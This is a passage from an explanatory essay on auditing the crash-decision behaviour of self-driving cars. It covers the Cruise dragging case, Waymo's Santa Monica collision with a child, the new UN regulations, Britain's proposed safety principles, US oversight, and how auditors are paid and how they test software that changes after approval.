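Exponent calculated that the Cruise car would have avoided the woman if the ADS had ordered braking 0.78 seconds before the impact, as she landed in its lane. Yet Exponent concluded in its summary that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the ADS had reacted to the Nissan hitting her two seconds earlier. The two statements are hard to reconcile, since an earlier reaction would have left more room to stop.

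Exponent also concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her. It assumed a reaction time of 2 to 3 seconds for an unexpected hazard at night. Even with the 1.1 to 1.6 seconds it used for an expected hazard, a driver who reacted only when she landed in the lane would have been too late.

Koopman objects that the standard of comparison keeps changing. The report accepts that the car accelerated towards a pedestrian because a computer was confident she would be gone, then excuses its late braking by comparing the car with a human driver. The human comparison counts against Cruise for the dragging, since Exponent acknowledges that an attentive driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

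In the public version of Exponent's report, Cruise blacked out much of the section on its collision rule, including the tables. An outsider can learn which response the car chose and why, but cannot check what the rule requires in other collisions.

### What Cruise told the regulators

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials on 3 October. Quinn Emanuel found that staff planned to play a 45-second video of the dragging and let it "speak for itself". In three of the meetings, internet problems probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly and in full, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. These included the meetings with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator. San Francisco's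 police, fire and transport officials saw the full video that day and discussed the dragging with Cruise.

NHTSA received a copy of the full video within hours, but Cruise left the dragging out of the written reports it sent the agency one day and ten days after the crash. It included the dragging in its 30-day report. The DMV said it first heard of the dragging from another agency, and suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October. According to NHTSA, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November because their software could make them pull over after a collision when they should have stayed still.

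Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. It found that managers had focused on correcting news stories that blamed the Cruise car for the first impact, but found no proof that anyone intended to mislead officials. It reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors, but none of the regulators. Its technical review could not establish which video Cruise had played for the DMV.

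Quinn Emanuel worked for both Cruise and GM. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, points out that the law firm documents Cruise's internal discussions at length but reports nothing about GM's. Exponent also worked for Cruise and relied on its data. Both firms published damaging findings, so their reports are still quite useful, but an investigator with independent access to the car's data would not have needed Cruise to mention the dragging.

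### Santa Monica: a child and a modelled driver

At about 8:30 on the morning of 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account, the child got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly between that car and a large SUV ahead of it. The Waymo car, coming the other way at 17 mph (27 km/h), braked but hit the child near its front right headlight. The child had minor injuries.

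The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier. After the collision, the car stopped almost immediately and, unlike the Cruise car, did not pull over by itself. A remote worker called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, where it waited for the police.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car detected the child as soon as they began to emerge from behind the SUV and slowed to under 6 mph before contact. It adds that, according to the company's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If that is right, the child benefited greatly, because the Waymo car's impact had less than a fifth of the energy that the human driver's would have had.

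After the crash, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough, given the school, the time of day and the children nearby (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). The investigation also covers how Waymo's cars behave around school zones, whether they obey speed limits, and what this car did after the impact. The NTSB is separately investigating the cause and had not published a probable cause by September 2026. California's DMV and Highway Patrol also reviewed the crash with Waymo, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*.

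The NTSB's preliminary account confirms that the car approached at 17 mph and braked, but it gives no speed at impact. The Robot Report noted soon after the crash that the comparison with a human was hard to verify because Waymo had released no video. A video would help, but an outsider would also need the model's assumptions, because small changes to them have large effects on its results.

If the Waymo car and the modelled driver both brake at 8 m/s², the Waymo car takes about 3.2 metres to slow from 17 to 6 mph, and the modelled driver takes about 1.2 metres to slow from 17 to 14 mph. The modelled driver therefore starts braking 2 metres later, which at 17 mph is about a quarter of a second. The modelled driver would hit the child at about 12 mph if the model's reaction time were a tenth of a second shorter, and at about 16 mph if it were a tenth of a second longer.

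The approach speed matters even more. Waymo's phrase "in this same situation" suggests that the modelled human also arrives at 17 mph. Suppose instead that she was still doing 15 mph after the school zone, took one second to react, and first saw the child at the same distance. She would hit the child at about 8 mph, close to the Waymo car's result. At 12 mph, she would stop in time with any reaction time above about 0.3 seconds. Waymo's comparison may therefore be right about how fast its car reacted without answering NHTSA's question of whether the car should have been going more slowly.

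To check the comparison, an outsider would need:

- the sensor data, to establish when any part of the child first became visible and how far away the car was
- the car's speed and braking at intervals much shorter than a second, including the speed at impact
- the model's reaction time, the moment from which it counts that time, and how hard it assumes a human brakes
- the human's assumed approach speed, and evidence of how fast attentive drivers pass that school at drop-off time
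- the range of results for plausible drivers, since a single figure of 14 mph hides how much they vary

The NTSB already has footage from a school security camera, which it can use to check Waymo's timings independently. Peer review is also useful because other researchers can examine the model's method, but reviewers of a general model have not checked the inputs for this crash. Waymo could also publish the same comparison for every serious crash involving its cars. Reporting the modelled human's speed only when Waymo's car does better would be misleading, even if the figures were accurate.

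## Who audits and what they may examine

In a third-party audit, a body independent of the manufacturer examines the company or its cars against stated criteria. Such an audit can take place before anyone is hurt and cover far more than a crash investigation, which studies one decision afterward. As of December 2026, most of the rules on what these auditors may examine are new or unfinished. A United Nations forum has approved rules that the largest car markets support, and Britain is drafting additional rules of its own. The United States lets manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

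### Process, documents and behaviour

A process audit examines how a company works, including who may approve a change to the planner and whether managers act on reports of danger. A document audit examines what the company has written about the car. The main document is usually the safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A behaviour audit examines what the car does in simulation, on a track or on the road.

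Suppose a manufacturer's cost function counts harm to the car's occupants twice as heavily as harm to people outside, which German and EU law forbid. A process auditor might find that an engineer proposed the weight, a committee reviewed it and a manager approved it, so the company could pass. A document auditor would find the weight if the safety case stated it, but not if it stated only that the planner minimises risk. A behaviour auditor could estimate the weight by varying the risks in a simulator until the car changed its choice.

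A trained network could learn to steer towards adults and away from children even if nobody wrote a weight for age. No document would mention this because nobody at the company would know about it. To find it, an auditor would need paired tests that change only a person's apparent age.

| Type of audit | Would it detect a weight that an engineer wrote? | Would it detect a preference learned in training? |
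|---|---|---|
| Process | Only if the auditor asks how the company checks its weights against the law | Only if the auditor asks whether the company runs paired tests, and follows up the results |
| Documents | Yes, if the documents state the weight | Only if the company has tested for the preference and reported it |
| Behaviour | Yes, if the weight is large enough to change the car's choices | Probably, with enough paired tests |

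The three types work best together. A process auditor can insist that the company runs paired tests on every version of its software, a document auditor can read the results, and a behaviour auditor can repeat a sample of the tests.

### The UN rules

In June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations voted for two closely related sets of rules on automated driving systems (ADS), one for each of the two treaties under which countries cooperate on vehicle rules. UN Regulation No. 185 comes under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 comes under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, and each country decides through its own procedures how much of the regulation to adopt.

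Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's members of the draft on 30 July and will treat it as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. The earliest it can take effect is therefore the end of January 2027, although UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave an expected date within about a month of the vote.

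*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes the safety checks in the draft global regulation. The manufacturer must run a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks from development until after the cars are on the road. Independent auditors from inside and outside the company periodically examine this system. The manufacturer must also write a safety case showing that the ADS is free from unreasonable risk. Authorities assess the simulators and other tests used to support the safety case, and may demand demonstrations, audits or more tests.

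Once the cars are on the road, the manufacturer must monitor them, investigate safety-relevant events and report these to the authorities. The cars must also record safety data in a standard format, and the manufacturer must supply the information needed to interpret it.

These rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and reporting than on strict pass-or-fail tests. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained this to the forum in March 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on a site that tracks UN vehicle regulations. The UN regime is therefore mainly an audit of process and documents. An authority can also audit behaviour, but how thoroughly it does so will depend on its staff and budget.

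Under proposed guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, an authority carrying out a process audit would check that the company's safety policy sets out principles and objectives, recognises the risks of the work, describes who is responsible for safety, gives evidence of commitment and explains how the company involves its staff. It could check all of this without learning what the car does when it can't avoid hitting someone.

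In a September 2026 paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs, Britain identified requirements in Regulation No. 185 with no provisions for assessing them, and assessment provisions that match no requirement. A manufacturer could therefore have a duty that authorities have no instructions to check.

### What manufacturers report after release

Reports required under these rules could show how a fleet distributes risk, but only if they cover the right events. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* describes a proposal to stop listing "collision" as an example of an ADS failing to meet its requirements. The stated reasons are that the ADS does not cause every collision and that some are unavoidable, such as when a person suddenly appears in the road. This is fair to manufacturers, but a crash-decision rule matters most in the collisions that a company would classify as unavoidable, so authorities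 need reports of those too, whether or not the ADS failed.

Near misses may be more useful because there are more of them. In October 2026, the European Commission presented research on warning measures that used American driving records with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. This means that the measure ranks a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88 per cent of the time.

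An authority could compare such measures across groups of road users. If a fleet's near misses with cars fell by half while those with cyclists stayed the same, the authority could investigate before many cyclists were hurt. But it could not tell from these figures whether the cause was a weight written into the software, a learned behaviour or poor detection.

### A competent and careful human driver

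The UN rules require an ADS to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, a general concept that they don't define with a number. Under the proposed guidance, manufacturers would explain how they apply this standard. They could compare the car with a model of a human driver, check it against a list of good driving behaviours, or do both. The guidance would not rank one approach above another.

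With a model driver, the result can depend on a single assumption, such as reaction time. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, and the driver can brake at 8 m/s². A model driver who reacts in 1 second stops after about 26 metres. One who reacts in 1.6 seconds hits the pedestrian at about 30 km/h. An ADS that hits the pedestrian at 20 km/h is worse than the first driver and better than the second. An auditor needs to know which driver the manufacturer chose, and whether it chose before or after seeing the results.

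The standard works reasonably well for questions like how early a car should brake. It is much less useful for deciding between a pedestrian and a cyclist when the car must hit one of them. Human drivers usually react by reflex in that situation, so manufacturers have no established careful choice to copy.

### Do the UN rules cover the choice of victim?

Under the draft, as quoted by Sidley, an ADS that can't avoid a collision "shall aim to mitigate its severity". A car that is certain to hit a pedestrian must therefore still try to slow down, a case that Responsibility-Sensitive Safety leaves open. But the requirement doesn't specify how to compare a severe injury to one person with minor injuries to three, or a risk to a passenger with a risk to someone outside.

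Sidley, UN News and *UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026) don't mention a rule on choosing between victims. This is only weak evidence that no such rule exists, because a summary could easily leave one out. The EU's ban on weighting people by personal characteristics, for example, takes up one short paragraph in a long annex. At least one respondent to a British consultation believed the UN rules already dealt with equality and fairness.

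The guidance can't add a missing rule. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes a May 2026 draft as explaining the requirements without adding obligations. A later version went to the forum in November, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists March 2027 for possible adoption. Guidance could still help by recommending that manufacturers state in the safety case how their planner trades one person's risk against another's, so that auditors would at least have a claim to test.

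### Britain's ten principles

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets up several checks on self-driving vehicles in Great Britain. Type approval covers technical standards, and Gardner expects the UN rules to play a central role in these. Authorisation then depends on whether the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. After that, a regulator can demand safety data and impose penalties, and independent inspectors can investigate incidents.

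When deciding on authorisation, the transport secretary must have "particular regard" to a statement of safety principles. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation document from June, proposes ten. A self-driving vehicle should:

1. follow traffic law and the Highway Code
2. stay under control at all times
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards
4. adapt to the road and the weather
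5. behave predictably
6. improve road safety for everyone
7. interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk
8. interact safely with the emergency services
9. drive itself only within the limits of its design
10. take account of the place where it operates.

Principle 6 comes closest to a crash-decision rule. The vehicle should seek to minimise risk to its occupants and other road users, and avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group". This goes further than the EU's test of overall risk, which a fleet could pass while injuring more cyclists than human drivers do. In Britain, someone would have to decide whether that increase was disproportionate. The consultation document's explanation is stricter than the principle's wording. It says that overall improvement should not come at the expense of any group's safety, which would rule out the increase.

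Under Principle 7, vehicles should be considerate around children, older adults and disabled people. This is uncontroversial in ordinary driving, where a car should give a child at the kerb more room. But a manufacturer might also read it as a reason to steer away from a child and towards an adult in an unavoidable crash, and the draft doesn't ban weighting by age. It also has no rule on how to rank occupants against people outside the car. Because of these gaps, a company could design a car for Britain that the EU would have to reject.

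The government decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage reduction in collisions compared with human drivers, partly because early deployments will be too small to produce reliable figures. It prefers to assess behaviours that an examiner can observe. Two government agencies have already adapted the human driving test framework for automated vehicles, initially for pilot schemes. The Dutch approval authority is considering a similar approach for lane-keeping systems, which would have to match a driver good enough to enter examiner training.

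The public can easily understand these audits of behaviour. But an examiner riding in a car won't see it choose between two victims, just as a human driving test doesn't include a fatal crash. The framework would also need simulated emergencies.

### What Britain left out, and why

The government left out three possible principles. It considered the ability to drive without human monitoring implicit in the principles it kept, and thought cyber resilience and explainability were best dealt with elsewhere. For cyber security, it pointed to a separate document on the wider regulatory framework, but it did not say where explainability would be covered.

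It also left out duties to install software updates, take full part in investigations and share lessons from incidents, because other parts of the regime can impose them. This seems reasonable, since a licence condition backed by a penalty is stronger than a principle the minister must consider.

The decision on explainability is more debatable. The Department for Transport had received 80 responses to an earlier call for evidence. Of the 61 respondents who answered the question about the three exclusions, 61 per cent agreed with the government's approach and 26 per cent disagreed. Some who disagreed said removing explainability could weaken ethical oversight and make fairness harder to ensure.

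Their concern is justified, but a general principle of explainability might not have helped much. A manufacturer could satisfy it with software that describes each manoeuvre in fluent English, even if the description did not match what caused the car to act. Auditors would gain more if manufacturers had to record the options a planner rejected or, for a learned planner, provide a copy to test.

Support for a fairness principle was much broader, at 85 per cent of those who answered. Some respondents also objected that the regime relied too heavily on safety cases written by manufacturers, without enough independent scrutiny, and compared it unfavourably with the regulation of medicines. Industry respondents wanted Britain to add nothing to the UN requirements. Parliament must approve the final statement, and the government expects the wider framework to be in place in the second half of 2027.

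### The United States

American manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, so no authority approves a car before it goes on sale. Federal law requires those standards to be specific and objective, and none yet covers how an automated driving system (ADS) drives. An auditor who found that a planner gave less weight to elderly people would have no federal crash-decision rule to apply.

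Federal oversight mostly begins after something has gone wrong. NHTSA, the federal vehicle-safety regulator, can investigate and press for a recall, as it did over Tesla's rolling stops. In 2021 it also ordered companies to report certain crashes involving an automated driving system (ADS). These reports help the agency spot patterns, but they don't explain why the planner chose its trajectory. Their accuracy also depends on the company's honesty and care. Cruise's early reports to the agency, for example, omitted that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

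Several federal proposals could change this. The SELF DRIVE Act, which Representative Bob Latta introduced in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and is meant to replace differing state rules with a federal framework. In January, NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) asked the public whether the draft UN rules were technically sound, compatible with American standards and good for innovation. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations, but that the text may still influence American regulators and companies.

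NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance and taking comments until July 2027. The fifteen possible chapters include safety cases, remote assistance and behaviour after a crash, the last of which would cover Cruise's rule about pulling over. No chapter title refers to how a car distributes risk among people. NHTSA could still include this under behavioural competencies, but companies would be free to ignore the guidance.

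### Audits that companies commission

A company can hire an auditor even when the law doesn't require one. Waymo did this in 2025 for its safety case programme and for the remote staff who assist its cars. Both are worth auditing, since a weak safety case can hide a hazard and a remote worker can give a car bad advice. But these audits cover processes and documents. A good result is evidence that Waymo argues its safety case and organises its work properly, but it doesn't show whether the car's learned planner would treat a child and an adult alike.

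The company also chooses the scope of a voluntary audit. To interpret a certificate, an outsider needs to know the criteria, the software version, what the auditor was allowed to see and whether anything failed. The reports Cruise commissioned after its crash were more informative than a certificate because they described failures in detail.

### Assessment, audit trail and adherence

In 2021, the engineer Gregory Falco, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman and colleagues proposed a general scheme for independent audits of AI systems. It has three elements: a risk assessment before the system goes into use, an audit trail of its operation, and a check that it follows local rules.

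The risk assessment would list conflicts like the car's choice between hitting a pedestrian, a cyclist and a crash barrier, and state how the planner should resolve them. The audit trail would record the estimated risks to each person and the trajectories the planner rejected. The adherence check would compare both with the law, for example by testing whether the planner gave the cyclist's safety at least as much weight as the passengers'.

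A risk assessment only states how the car is meant to behave, so auditors need records that show whether it does, and those records are hard to judge without a rule to compare them with. The scheme depends most on the adherence check, but where the law is vague, the auditor has to choose the standard. For example, two auditors applying Germany's ban on weighting "personal characteristics" to the same car could disagree about whether fragility counts as one.

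Like the ethical black box, the audit trail needs adapting for learned planners. In October 2026, Japan asked the UN's drafting group to consider new requirements for end-to-end systems. Japan was concerned that outsiders have limited insight into how these systems select actions, and that the systems' behaviour is hard to reproduce and to trace to a cause after an accident.

### More than a good average

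Philip Koopman, who analyzed the Cruise crash, and the legal scholar William Widen argue that a car can be safer than human drivers on average and still not be acceptably safe. They say a manufacturer should also avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable people, keep its cars from driving in ways that would be negligent for a human, follow the industry's safety engineering standards, and fix any dangerous recurring fault even if the fleet's overall record is good.

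Suppose human drivers would kill 100 people a year in a region, and an automated fleet would kill 60. Five of the 60 die because the cars ignore a certain type of temporary stop sign. The fleet easily passes a test of average safety. But twenty years of safe driving would not excuse a human driver in court if she ran a stop sign and killed someone. Koopman and Widen would hold the manufacturer to the same standard.

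Critics can reply that delaying the fleet until it is faultless would lead to 40 more deaths a year. That is a strong argument against banning the fleet, but a weak one against requiring the company to fix the fault, since the fix would save another five people. The criteria are most convincing as a list of what a manufacturer must keep correcting.

They also help an auditor decide which data to request. The Department for Transport cites Waymo's research on 56.7 million miles without a human driver, which found 85 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers. Injury crashes were 92 per cent lower for pedestrians and 82 per cent lower for cyclists. These separate figures are good evidence that Waymo's cars did not achieve their lower overall crash rate by putting pedestrians and cyclists at greater risk. An auditor checking for negligence would have to examine the remaining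 crashes one by one.

### Trade secrets

Manufacturers object that an audit could expose software that cost billions to develop. Auditors can address much of this concern by keeping the code confidential and publishing only their criteria and results. They may not need to see the code if they can test the software in a simulator, using a copy they can run but not read.

There is also little reason to keep a crash-decision rule itself secret. A competitor who learns that a company weights passengers and pedestrians equally learns almost nothing about how to build a self-driving car. Nuro has published its rule. People who share the road with a car also have a strong claim to know how it treats them. The estimates behind the rule, such as how likely a cyclist is to swerve, are more commercially valuable, and an auditor could reasonably keep them private.

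Secrecy between companies may be harder to solve. Britain has suggested that authorities could approve an ADS separately from the vehicle, as they do with some components, so that one audit could serve several car makers. In its paper, Britain lists independent audits among the benefits but warns that companies might withhold information and that legal responsibility could become unclear. A car maker might sell a vehicle without knowing its crash-decision rules, so the auditor would need a right to question the ADS supplier directly.

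### Who pays the auditor

An auditor whose client can replace it has a reason to be lenient. Suppose an audit firm earns £200,000 a year from a manufacturer and expects to keep the contract for five more years. If the firm reports a forbidden rule and the manufacturer switches to another auditor, the firm loses £1 million.

A regulator can change this calculation by repeating some audits and penalising audit firms that hid a problem. If it repeats one audit in ten and always finds the hidden rule, the penalty has to exceed £10 million before a firm should expect to lose money by hiding it. If it repeats half of them, a penalty above £2 million is enough. Losing its licence to audit any manufacturer could easily cost a large firm that much.

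It would be simpler to stop manufacturers from choosing their auditors. Companies could pay a levy to the regulator, which would then appoint auditors and change them every few years. This would remove most of the financial pressure on auditors, but not all, because the few people with the right expertise often move between auditors and manufacturers. The regulator would also need enough expertise to recognise a poor audit. A report paid for by the company can still be useful, as the damaging findings in Cruise's reports show, but the company should not control both the auditor's fee and the scope of the audit.

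### Software that changes after approval

An audit applies only to the version the auditor examined, and the next retraining may make its results out of date. Some respondents in Britain wanted vehicles to need fresh authorisation after major changes. It is hard to say which changes to a learned planner are major, since a small amount of new training data can affect how it behaves in rare situations that nobody thought to check.

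The Netherlands has suggested auditing the process instead. In its October 2026 proposal, a company would run an "AI management system" covering its data, training, testing and updates, and authorities would not have to approve each new version of the model. This would let companies release safety fixes quickly, but a forbidden preference acquired in retraining could also reach cars on the road unless the company's own tests found it.

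A reasonable compromise is to repeat the behavioural tests automatically for every release and call in the auditor only when the results change. Three thousand paired tests need 6,000 simulated runs, which 100 computers can finish in an hour if each run takes a minute. That is little trouble for a company that already tests every release in simulation. The auditor would have to supply new, secret scenes each time.

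Even then, a network that treats people differently in 0.1 per cent of scenes has about a 5 per cent chance of passing each time. A developer who kept making superficial changes and trying again would be more likely than not to pass within 14 attempts. The auditor therefore needs the results of every attempt, including those for versions the developer never released.
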